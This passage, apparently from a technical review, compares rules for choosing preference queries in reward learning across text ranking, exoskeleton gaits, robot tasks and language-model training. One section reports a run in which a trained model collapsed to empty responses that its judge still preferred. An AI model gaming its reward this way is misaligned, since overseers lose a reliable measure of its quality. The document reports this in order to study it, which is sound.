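| No questions (COALA alone) | 32% | 48% | 53% |
| Random pairs | 35% | 49% | 56% |
| Information gain | 30% | 37% | 47% |
| Thompson sampling hybrid | 27% | 35% | 41% |
| Expected improvement | 62% | 75% | 78% |

Information gain and the Thompson hybrid at first made the ranking worse than it was before the system asked anything. Simpson and colleagues explain that the most uncertain answers are mostly poor ones. When the system compares two poor answers, its estimate for the winner rises, sometimes above better answers that COALA had ranked higher. With more questions, the system becomes more certain about the poor answers and the ranking recovers. Expected improvement avoids most of this problem because it includes the favourite in every comparison.

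Accuracy fell more with another pretrained model, which described each answer by 768 features instead of 50, far too many to learn about from ten questions. After ten questions chosen by information gain, the accepted answer ranked first only 8% to 14% of the time, compared with 40% to 62% before any questions.

The test favours expected improvement because the measure counts only the top answer and the simulated person is very good at recognising it. The accepted answer overlaps perfectly with itself, so it scores 1, and the simulated person would choose it over an answer scoring 0.2 more than 90% of the time. Someone who doesn't yet know the answer may find that choice harder. Also, if the system underestimates the best option, expected improvement may never show it. In the simulations by Astudillo and colleagues, a similar rule did well early but later fell behind.

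### Ranking ten thousand summaries

The researchers also tested the rules on news summaries. For each topic, they built 10,000 candidate summaries from randomly chosen sentences and allowed 20 comparisons. The simulated person preferred summaries that resembled an expert's, but was right only 66% of the time, about as often as real people in an earlier study.

They measured the quality of the 100 highest-ranked summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between predicted and true scores across all 10,000 summaries. The figures below are averages over three collections of news articles.

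| Rule | Quality of the top 100 | Correlation over all summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Random pairs | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Information gain | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Thompson sampling hybrid | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Expected improvement | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Expected improvement again did best at the top of the ranking, but it did worse than information gain and the Thompson hybrid over the whole range. The hybrid had the highest correlation, even though information gain is the rule designed to learn every reward. But the hybrid used information gain to choose the second summary in each pair, so its result can't be credited to Thompson sampling alone.

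The reward model also mattered. When the researchers started from a better pretrained scorer, random pairs with a simple Bradley–Terry model gave a correlation of 0.45. With a Gaussian process, the Thompson hybrid gave 0.44 and information gain 0.40.

A further experiment suggests that a system can train well without accurate estimates of every reward. Simpson and colleagues trained a summary-writing system on the true scores, then repeated the training while giving the same low reward to a growing share of the worst summaries. The system's summaries improved until that share reached about 90% of the candidates. So the rewards didn't have to distinguish between poor summaries, as long as they separated poor summaries from good ones.

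They then trained the same system on rewards learned from 100 comparisons. On the 2001 collection, its summaries scored 0.100 for overlap with the word pairs in an expert's summary when expected improvement had chosen the comparisons, 0.070 with information gain and 0.057 with random selection. They did not include the Thompson hybrid in this test.

### Two ways to fit an exoskeleton

Poor options matter more with a lower-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs, because an unsuitable gait can feel uncomfortable or unsafe. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used Thompson sampling to find each wearer's most comfortable gait.

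Their method, CoSpar, builds on self-sparring but replaces the tally of wins with a Gaussian process, so a result for one step length also informs the estimates for similar lengths. For each trial, CoSpar:

1. draws one reward function from the posterior and selects the gait that scores highest;
2. asks the wearer to compare that gait with the previous one;
3. lets the wearer suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step;
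4. records the suggestion as another comparison, in which the suggested gait beats the one just tried.

A wearer who compares each gait with the previous one gives 149 comparisons from 150 trials, whereas showing a new pair for each question gives only 75. In simulations with 100 random reward functions, learning was slowest with new pairs, and suggestions helped in every version of the method.

Three able-bodied people then completed 20 trials each, with 15 step lengths from 8 to 18 centimetres. Afterwards they tried, in random order, three gaits that the system had rated best, average and worst. All three people ranked the gaits in the same order as the system. The chance of this by guesswork is one in 216, but the test was fairly easy because the gaits were far apart in predicted comfort, so it does not show that CoSpar can distinguish the best step length from the ones next to it.

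In simulations, CoSpar learned a sharp peak around the best option but was much less accurate elsewhere. Li and colleagues, a team that included six of the seven people who developed CoSpar, wanted to understand how comfort depends on the way the exoskeleton walks across a wider range of gaits, so they used information gain instead. Their method, ROIAL, covered 1,750 gaits, which combined different step lengths, step durations and amounts of pelvic roll and pitch.

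Information gain ignores comfort, so on its own it could keep selecting gaits that people hate. To limit this, the wearer labels every gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and can also compare it with the previous one. ROIAL then considers a gait *x* only if

$$\mu(x) + \lambda\,\sigma(x) > b_1$$

where μ is the gait's estimated reward, σ is the uncertainty about it, and $b_1$ is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad". With a positive λ, any gait that might be tolerable stays available, much as RUCB's pool keeps any option that might be the best. A negative λ excludes doubtful gaits. In simulations, setting λ to −0.45 reduced the number of very bad gaits without making predictions about the others less accurate. ROIAL picks the remaining gait whose label and comparison together should provide the most information. The labels are useful because a choice among four categories can provide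 up to two bits, twice as much as a comparison.

Three people without disabilities each completed 30 trials for learning and ten for testing. Most predicted labels were within one category of the label the wearer gave. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because predicting "neutral" every time would also have come within one category for any gait that wasn't very bad, and the system avoided testing gaits it expected to be very bad.

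The estimates did reveal patterns that CoSpar would probably have missed. All three people disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The two experienced users' preferences seemed to depend most on step duration and pelvic roll, and the newcomer's on pelvic pitch. These differences may not be due to experience, since there were only three people.

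The aim also affected how the researchers saved computing time. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) reports that CoSpar becomes intractable with large sets of gaits because it maintains one posterior over all of them. Its follow-up method considers only gaits along a single line at a time. Li and colleagues point out that these lines favour regions that already look good, which helps to find the best gait but not to map the rest. ROIAL instead considers 500 gaits chosen at random before each trial.

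Both choices are well reasoned, but neither team tested another rule on its participants, so the studies do not show how much the choice of rule helped. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) draw the same distinction in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning. They recommend Thompson sampling and maximum-regret queries for finding the best trajectory, and include them only as extra benchmarks because the library is mainly for learning rewards.

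### Learning from recorded movements

A robot can also learn from recordings, without running new and possibly unsafe movements. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) used recordings to compare information gain with a simpler rule called *disagreement*. Under this rule, the system trains an *ensemble*, a group of reward models with different random starting points, and asks about the pair of clips on which their predictions are most evenly split. If a fraction *p* of the models predict that the first clip will win, the pair's score is *p*(1 − *p*).

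The disagreement score counts how many models predict that each clip will win but ignores the predicted probabilities. If half the models give the first clip a 51% chance of winning and the other half give it 49%, the score is as high as for the disputed pair described earlier, with predictions of 90% and 10%. But the person's answer would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information instead of 0.53.

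The researchers first checked whether the reward affected the robot's behaviour. On many standard tasks, training with the same reward for every action worked about as well as training with the true reward, particularly when the recordings showed only experts, because the robot could copy them. Such tasks cannot show which rule learns better rewards, so the main comparison used five tasks on which the reward mattered.

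A simulated person always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The system asked for 10 or 15 answers on the mazes and about 200 on the simulated cheetah. In the table, 100 is the performance of a robot trained on the true reward and 0 is the performance of random behaviour.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 |
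| Running cheetah | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is the best choice. They also say it beat random selection on all five tasks, but the traffic result contradicts this. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the ranking of the selection methods can change with the algorithm used to train the robot. With a different algorithm, information gain scored 100 and 115 on the two mazes, while disagreement scored 55 and 33.

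The rules differ much less in how well the resulting reward model predicts new comparisons. After ten rounds of questions, accuracy averaged 91% over six tasks with either disagreement or information gain, and 86% with random pairs. On the traffic task, disagreement gave more accurate predictions than random pairs (88% against 84%) but led to worse driving, so a more accurate reward model did not guarantee better behaviour.

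Six people then taught the system to reach a goal in the medium maze. Retraining the ensemble between questions took too long, so each person judged 100 random pairs in advance, and each rule selected 15 of those judgments. The average score was 120 with random selection and 117 with either disagreement or information gain, compared with 135 for the true reward. The researchers suggest that 100 pairs were too few to choose from. When they pooled all 600 judgments, disagreement and random selection both scored about 123, and information gain scored 104.

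### When the reward model is a neural network

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) addresses the slow retraining. A neural network has thousands of weights, so keeping a full posterior over them takes a lot of computation. The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly and finds 200 directions that capture most of the changes in its weights. It then keeps a normal distribution over positions along those directions and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking uncertain quantities. Each update uses only the latest answer, and training was about five times as fast as with an ensemble.

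One study compared information gain, disagreement and maximum entropy sampling on 12 simulated robot tasks. In each run, the system started with eight answers and then asked about 60 more pairs, chosen from 150,000. The answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. The study measured success by the probability the reward model gave to the answers in 3,000 test comparisons.

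Zhou and Biyik paired each rule with five ways of representing uncertainty, and report that information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five. Their statistical tests support a more cautious conclusion. The table shows how much information gain improved on random selection, measured by the average height of the learning curve.

| Way of representing uncertainty | Improvement over random | *p*-value |
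|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Information gain clearly helped three of the methods, but it made little difference to PreferenceEKF, and dropout did slightly worse with it on average. How the system represented uncertainty often mattered more than the rule for choosing questions. When information gain chose the questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.25 higher than dropout and 0.21 higher than the Laplace approximation. Similarly, in the simulated food test by Canal and colleagues, random questions with a good posterior beat two older active methods.

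This is stronger evidence about reward accuracy than the 2023 study provides, because the researchers ran each task 12 times instead of three. But the conditions suited information gain. The simulated person answered according to the learner's own model, and the researchers measured prediction accuracy across all kinds of pairs, not just those involving good options. When the researchers used labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted the answers well. The researchers attribute this to differences between the people.

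They also used the learned rewards to train robots, and all the methods led to similar behaviour. The rewards may still have differed in quality, since some of the recordings came from the cheetah and hopping-robot collections on which Shin and colleagues had found that a constant reward worked nearly as well as the true one.

### Where does RUCB fit in?

None of these studies tested RUCB, and APReL does not include it. The original version would probably do badly with so few questions because it keeps a separate record for every pair. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 summaries form about 50 million. RUCB treats unseen pairs as completely uncertain, so its first ten or twenty choices would be almost random. The results for random pairs are therefore a rough guide to its likely performance. A version that shares information between similar options, such as the kernel version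 tested by Pásztor and colleagues, would be a fairer test, but their experiments ran for 2,000 comparisons.

The text-ranking and simulated-robot studies also measured only what the system had learned, not how good the options were while it was learning. They therefore provide little evidence about cumulative regret, which is the main reason to use RUCB or double Thompson sampling. The exoskeleton is the clearest case here in which regret matters. A fair test would give the same wearers gaits chosen by different rules and record their comfort in every trial.

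## Which rule helps when training language models?

Four studies since 2024 have tested selection rules for training language models on preferences, and they disagree about which rule is best. All four used simulated answers. Companies that train chatbots on people's preferences collect tens of thousands of comparisons. For each comparison, one or more language models write several responses to a prompt, and a judge compares two of them. The next comparison usually has a new prompt, so an answer helps only if the system can generalise from one prompt to another.

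### From comparisons to a trained model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers usually fit a reward model first, by making the observed choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, and then use it to train the language model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

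$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability the language model now gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this training, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training on each comparison makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

With either method, the size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite result. An answer the model predicted with 95% confidence therefore has about a tenth of the effect of one it predicted with 50%.

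The selection rules also need a measure of uncertainty. Three of the four studies get it from an *epistemic neural network*, which is related to the ensembles in the robotics tests but needs less computation. ("Epistemic" uncertainty is the part that more data could remove, unlike the noise in people's answers.) A large pretrained network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and several small networks, called heads, each turn that list into a reward. To keep the heads different, researchers either penalise each one for moving far from its random starting weights or add a fixed random network to it. The heads' rewards become similar where there are many relevant comparisons and continue to differ elsewhere.

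Each head is a rough draw from the posterior. Thompson sampling can pick a head at random, an upper-confidence rule can add a multiple of the heads' standard deviation to their average, and an information rule can select pairs on which the heads' predictions disagree.

### Picking the best of a hundred responses

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared four ways of choosing a pair. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, supplied the responses:

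- *Passive exploration* took two responses as the language model produced them.
- *Boltzmann exploration* generated 100 responses and favoured those with high predicted rewards, using a reward model with no measure of uncertainty.
- *Infomax* chose the pair, out of 100 responses, on which the heads' predicted preference probabilities varied most.
- *Double Thompson sampling* (D-TS) picked one of ten heads at random and took the response to which it gave the highest reward, then repeated the draw until it found a different response.

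Infomax is similar to mutual information but favours close calls more. The disputed pair described earlier, with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, has a variance of 0.16, and the indifferent pair has none. But a pair with predictions of 0.99 and 0.91 has the same variance as one with predictions of 0.54 and 0.46, although an answer about the first gives about six times as much information (0.028 bits against 0.005).

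The answers came from a simulator, a reward model that the researchers built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices from Anthropic's public datasets. It predicted about 75% of held-out human choices correctly. Its answers were noisy, so when asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time on average, roughly as often as would a person who picks the better response three times in four.

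The researchers trained the reward model on each batch of 32 answers but never changed Gemini Nano. To measure progress, they generated 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and picked the one with the highest learned reward for each prompt. They then calculated how often the simulator would prefer it to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

D-TS did best, needing only about 3,000 comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind D-TS. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information even when that information didn't help find good responses. Simpson and colleagues had seen the opposite pattern with text ranking, where information gain did badly at first and recovered later, but they allowed only ten or twenty questions.

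Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that don't measure uncertainty, but D-TS beat it easily. One prompt shows how measuring uncertainty helped. The simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Boltzmann exploration ended up predicting that the worse response would win. D-TS also made this mistake at some points, but its confidence interval still included the correct answer, and after 40,000 queries it predicted correctly.

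The researchers also checked whether the disagreement between the heads was informative. The ensemble predicted single answers about as well as the ordinary reward model, but it was much better at predicting several answers jointly, which requires modeling how one answer is related to another.

The test suited D-TS because success meant finding the best of 100 responses. A reward model could do well on it and still be unable to rank the poor responses.

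### Learning while the language model improves

A team with several of the same members then let the language model change as the answers arrived. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of Google's Gemma with nine billion parameters, and used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate people's choices. Their method, which they call *information-directed exploration*, repeats these steps:

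1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the system finds the pair on which 100 heads disagree most, again measured by the variance of the predicted preference probability.
3. The simulator chooses between the two responses.
4. The system updates the reward model and the heads.
5. It updates the language model to favour responses with higher predicted rewards, then starts again with new prompts.

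The method's selection rule is essentially the infomax rule that performed worse than D-TS in 2024. Despite the method's name, it does not weigh information against regret, as information-directed sampling does. The main difference from the earlier experiment is the pool of responses. Gemini Nano produced poor responses throughout that experiment, so infomax could keep selecting them. Here the responses come from a model that is improving, so the rule should select poor responses less often over time, even though nothing in it excludes them.

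The selected pairs look sensible. In one prompt, the task was to say whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Among pairs of the 16 responses, the heads' predictions differed least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral." A person's choice between the first two would show at most a preference about wording.

The full method matched offline RLHF using fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. But the two differ in more than how they choose questions. Offline RLHF collects every comparison on responses from the original language model, then fits the reward model, and only then trains the language model. Asghari and colleagues also tested a periodic version, which restarts training with fresh responses after every 25,600 comparisons, and an online version, which updates both models after every batch but compares two randomly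 chosen responses from the 16.

The online version did much better than the offline one without any clever choice of questions. It also depended on a small change to the training signal. If the reward model gives response *Y* a probability *p* of beating response *Y′*, the signal for *Y* is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Without the small positive number ε, which the researchers call an *affirmative nudge*, a response with an 80% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. Online training without ε improved the model for a while and then made it much worse. Including ε prevented the decline without requiring slower learning.

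The fairest test of the selection rule is therefore to compare the full method with the online version that uses random pairs. The full method did better, so choosing the pairs helped. But the tenfold saving combines the effects of online updates, the nudge and the selection rule, and the researchers do not give a separate figure for the selection rule.

They also forecast a thousandfold saving, with one million comparisons doing the work of a billion. This comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate *w* against the original model after *n* comparisons,

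$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline half of the forecast extends its curve about 5,000 times beyond the data. The tenfold saving is a measurement, but the thousandfold saving depends on whether both curves keep their shape.

### Thirty language models and one judge

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of selection rules for language models. It used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and collected a response to each prompt from each of 30 open-weight models. The models ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, so the responses varied widely in quality.

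Each selection rule chose one pair of responses per prompt. A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, scored every response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. After each batch of 64 prompts, the system updated an epistemic neural network with 20 heads, which supplied the uncertainty estimates for choosing the next pairs.

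The researchers then tested each finished dataset in two ways. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on it with DPO and measured the model's average improvement on four benchmarks, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. They also used the dataset to train a new reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a measure of how well reward models recognise better responses.

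Three of the rules came from the dueling-bandit literature. D-TS drew a reward for each response at random from its confidence interval and chose the response with the highest draw, then drew again to choose the opponent. MaxMinLCB chose the response with the best worst case and paired it with the opponent that produced that worst case. InfoMax chose the pair with the widest confidence interval for the preference probability. The researchers did not run RUCB.

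They also proposed two rules of their own, which look for a large difference in quality. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) takes the highest response in one random draw and the lowest in another. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair in which one response has the highest optimistic chance of beating the other:

$$\arg\max_{j \neq k} \; s\big(\bar{r}_j - \underline{r}_k\big)$$

Here *s* is the logistic function, $\bar{r}_j$ is the upper bound on the reward of response *j*, and $\underline{r}_k$ is the lower bound on the reward of response *k*. Both rules build on the "delta learning hypothesis" of Geng and colleagues (2025), which holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is.

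The table shows the judge's average scores for the winning and losing responses in each dataset, followed by the improvement over the starting model in each test.

| Rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Benchmarks after DPO | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| D-TS | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
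| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 on the benchmarks or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. After DPO, all three dueling-bandit rules did significantly worse than random selection and did not differ significantly from each other. On RewardBench 2, D-TS and MaxMinLCB also did significantly worse than random selection, while InfoMax scored 0.019 higher, just below the threshold. The result for MaxMinLCB is more credible because Pásztor and Krause, who helped develop it, also worked on this study.

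### Why clear gaps trained better

D-TS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as their designers intended, but paired each with another that was nearly as good. The average gap between winner and loser was 0.27 points for D-TS and 0.18 for MaxMinLCB, against 0.96 for random pairs and 2.78 for DRTS. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a large gap gives a clearer, less noisy training signal. When the gap is narrow, DPO also trains the language model to avoid a response almost as good as the one it learns to imitate.

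Pairs of responses that are close in quality are even harder to learn from because the judge is more likely to mislabel them. On one benchmark, its choices matched human preferences only 63% of the time.

In the running example, a version of DRTS with the Bradley–Terry model would compare A with C, the pair that none of the earlier rules chose, more than 80% of the time. For DPO, the answer can be predictable as long as it correctly labels a good response and a bad one, because the language model learns from the contrast between them.

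InfoMax failed for a different reason. It mostly chose responses from small, older language models, whose quality was erratic and therefore hard to predict. The winning responses in its pairs scored only 3.67 on average, so DPO taught the language model to imitate mediocre responses. The same data worked about as well as random pairs for training the reward model, which doesn't need good responses to imitate.

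InfoMax measures only the width of an interval, so this does not test mutual information. Zhao and Jun object that a wide interval may already settle which response is better. InfoMax partly meets this objection by converting rewards to probabilities before measuring the width. An interval from 4 to 6 becomes 98.2% to 99.8%, while an equally wide one from −1 to 1 becomes 27% to 73%.

A more serious fault is that InfoMax calculates a separate interval for each response's reward and then combines the two as if they were unrelated. Suppose two language models both write "Positive." and the uncertainty about that response's reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. With the setting used for DPO (two standard deviations either way), InfoMax gives the first copy anything from a 12% to an 88% chance of beating the second, when the true chance is 50%. Volume removal has a similar fault with identical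 options. The two Google studies avoid InfoMax's fault by comparing both responses under the same head, so identical responses always have a predicted probability of 50%.

### How firm is the result?

Choosing pairs with clear gaps seems to reliably improve results after DPO. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 chosen at random or by a dueling-bandit rule. Much of the average improvement comes from AlpacaEval 2, one of the four benchmarks. Without it, DRTS still gains 0.083 and DeltaUCB 0.067, compared with 0.036 for random pairs and 0.019 for D-TS. Both new rules also beat the original preference data on three other sets of prompts, the largest of which has 272,000 prompts.

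The advantage for reward models is much less certain. The researchers ran the two new rules with five random seeds to check stability. After DPO, DRTS averaged +0.114 and DeltaUCB +0.101, a little below the figures in the table but still more than twice the result for random pairs. On RewardBench 2, DRTS averaged +0.277 and DeltaUCB +0.282, about the same as random selection. The researchers do not explain the drop. They had chosen each rule's settings by its scores on these same tests, which tends to favour lucky runs. They had also tuned the rules separately for DPO and for reward models, so the repeats may have used different settings from the original run.

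Two simpler methods show that other factors matter besides the size of the gap. One had the judge score all 30 responses and paired the best with the worst. This produced the largest gap, but it gained 0.111 after DPO, less than DRTS. The other always paired a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters with one of 0.6 billion and assumed, without using a judge, that the larger model's response was better. It had the best result after DPO (+0.137) but by far the worst on RewardBench 2 (+0.100), probably because a reward model trained on responses from only two models learns little about responses from other sources.

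How well a rule works also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules. Random pairs and D-TS did much better than they had with DPO, provided the dataset was large, but the fixed Qwen pairing did much worse. The poor results of D-TS in the first experiment were therefore partly due to DPO.

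### When random pairs are hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of whether a preference for clear gaps also helps when all the responses come from one language model. It uses *online* DPO, in which the language model being trained writes the responses, and compares random pairs with a two-stage rule called *active preference learning* (APL). APL first picks the prompts for which the language model's output is least certain. From the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's own reward, the formula given above.

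The experiments compared the rules by training four language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to OpenAI's GPT-5. Each combination of model, judge and task had three training runs per rule, and the measure of success was how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original's. Seven standard benchmarks tested general abilities, to detect models that did better with the judge but got worse at other tasks.

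Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The 17 include all six combinations with a judge from the GPT-5 family, which the table shows.

| Task | Model | Judge | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 mini | 86% | 79% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85% | 66% |
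| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5 mini | 69% | 65% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 nano | 53% | 49% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 mini | 58% | 52% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 55% | 49% |

With GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, the judge rated the model slightly worse after training with APL than before. APL also took 20 times as long per round, at 181 seconds compared with nine. But on the harmlessness task, the models trained with APL kept slightly more of their general abilities.

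Win rates alone could be misleading. In one run, Gemma 2B learned from a safety-focused reward model called Beaver. Gemma's responses averaged 206 characters at the start, but after 500 steps all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time.

Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may at least make such collapses rarer. With Gemma 2B and Beaver, random pairs reduced accuracy on the standard benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while APL left it unchanged. One collapse in three runs, with the other two fine, would produce figures like these. On the instruction task, the pattern was sometimes reversed. When Llama learned from DeBERTa, APL reduced accuracy by 9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 18.9, and random pairs raised it by 1.1. A few collapses among so many groups of three runs don't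 show that either rule is safer.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, on small models and two public datasets. That rule, APL, is also quite different from the three families covered here. Uncertainty about what to write differs from uncertainty about what a person prefers. A prompt for a poem has thousands of reasonable continuations, even if the system knows the reader's taste well. APL has no ensemble and no posterior over rewards, so its failure shows little about Thompson sampling or mutual information.

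### Why the studies disagree

The studies gave the selection rules different work to do.

| Study | Responses to choose from | What the comparisons train | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 from one fixed model | A reward model that picks the best of 100 | D-TS |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the model in training | A reward model and a language model together | Most disagreement between heads |
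| Melikidze and colleagues | One from each of 30 models | A language model, or a separate reward model | DRTS or DeltaUCB |
| Oh and colleagues | Several from the model in training | A language model, with no separate reward model | Random, in most cases |

When DPO uses a fixed dataset, the language model trains on the same pairs that the judge compares. A pair that is hard to judge may be useful to ask about but less useful for training. The method of Asghari and colleagues asks the judge about the pair on which the heads disagree most, but trains the language model mainly on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the 16, so the model learns from clear gaps even when the judge's questions are hard. This may be why a rule that seeks information worked well there and a similar one failed with DPO.

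The same distinction helps explain a conflict with Zhao and Jun, who favour near-ties because they want a reward model to rank every pair correctly. D-TS also selected near-ties and still produced a poor reward model, but almost all of these were between excellent responses, so the reward model was trained on few bad ones. That mattered less in the 2024 study because the reward model only had to pick the best of a single language model's responses.

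A rule that prefers clear gaps between responses can help only if the pool contains them. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to the 15 largest of their 30 language models, performance fell substantially. With just the five largest and the five smallest, performance stayed close to that with all 30. Responses from a single language model to the same prompt are likely to be more alike, so any selection rule has less variety to choose from. Oh and colleagues give a related explanation for their own result, that responses from the model being trained are already useful enough for random pairs to train it well.

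APL's way of measuring gaps may also have hurt its results. It selects pairs on which the language model in training already has a strong preference. If the judge agrees, DPO makes only a small adjustment, because the result was easy to predict. DRTS and DeltaUCB measure the gap with a separate reward model. When DPO training on their finished datasets begins, the language model has not yet moved from its starting point, so DPO gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Even an obvious comparison therefore has a large effect at first.

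The quality of the uncertainty estimate could matter as much here as it did in Zhou and Biyik's robot tasks. Many active methods use simplified approximations of the reward model, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good these are for deep networks. The language-model studies also differ in how they implement Thompson sampling. In the 2024 study, one head scored all the responses in each draw, which preserved what the heads implied about how the responses compared. ActiveUltraFeedback drew each response's reward separately from its own interval, which discards that information. None of the four studies kept the rule fixed and changed only the uncertainty estimate, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two D-TS results comes from how the rewards were drawn.

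## What if people do not answer as the model assumes?

Many of the simulated people in these experiments answered using the same formula that the system used to interpret their answers, and the language-model studies replaced people with a judge model. Real people get tired, change their minds and guess when a choice is close. They can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. How much harm this does depends on the selection rule, because the rules rest on different assumptions.

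### What the rules assume

| Rule | Must one option beat all the others? | Prior | Formula linking rewards to answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUCB | Yes | None | None |
| D-TS | No | One for each pair | None |
| Information gain, separate records | No | One for each pair | None |
| Thompson sampling or information gain, shared rewards | Yes, and the rest must follow a consistent order | One over all the rewards | Bradley–Terry or similar |

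A prior matters most when there are few answers. After a 3–1 record, the flat prior in D-TS gives the leader an 81% chance of being better. But in one set of rankers that Wu and Liu tested, every win probability was between 0.46 and 0.54. If 0.46 and 0.54 were the only possible values, and equally likely, the same record would give the leader only a 58% chance.

All the rules in the table also assume that preferences stay the same. In the running example, RUCB has compared A with B about 350 times by question 1,000, so A would have won about 210 times and B about 140. If the person's taste then reversed and B began to win 60% of the time, B would need about 350 more comparisons to match A's total, because old wins count as much as new ones.

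### When the noise level is wrong

A system that learns shared rewards also needs to know how consistently people answer. Suppose the difference in reward between two options has an expected value of *m* and a variance of *v*, and the noise in the person's answer has standard deviation σ. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, write the information gain as

$$I = h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\sigma^2}}\right)\right) - \mathbb{E}_{z}\!\left[h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+\sqrt{v}\,z}{\sigma}\right)\right)\right]$$

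where *z* is a standard normal variable. Consider two pairs. In the close pair, the expected difference is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the options are probably similar. In the wide pair, the expected difference is 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the gain from each in bits.

| Noise (σ) | Close pair | Wide pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
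| 1 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

If the true noise is 1 but the system assumes 0.1, it asks about the close pair and calculates that the answer will provide 0.80 bits of information. Even interpreted with the correct noise level, the answer would provide only 0.10 bits, about a quarter of what the wide pair offers. The system also overestimates how much the answer shows. After one response, it assigns a 94% probability to the chosen option being better, when the correct figure is 65%.

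Overestimating the noise loses less information in this example than underestimating it. A system that assumes a noise of 1 when the true value is 0.1 asks about the wide pair and loses a quarter of the available information. A high guess therefore looks safer than a low one when the noise level is uncertain. RUCB avoids the problem because it only counts wins.

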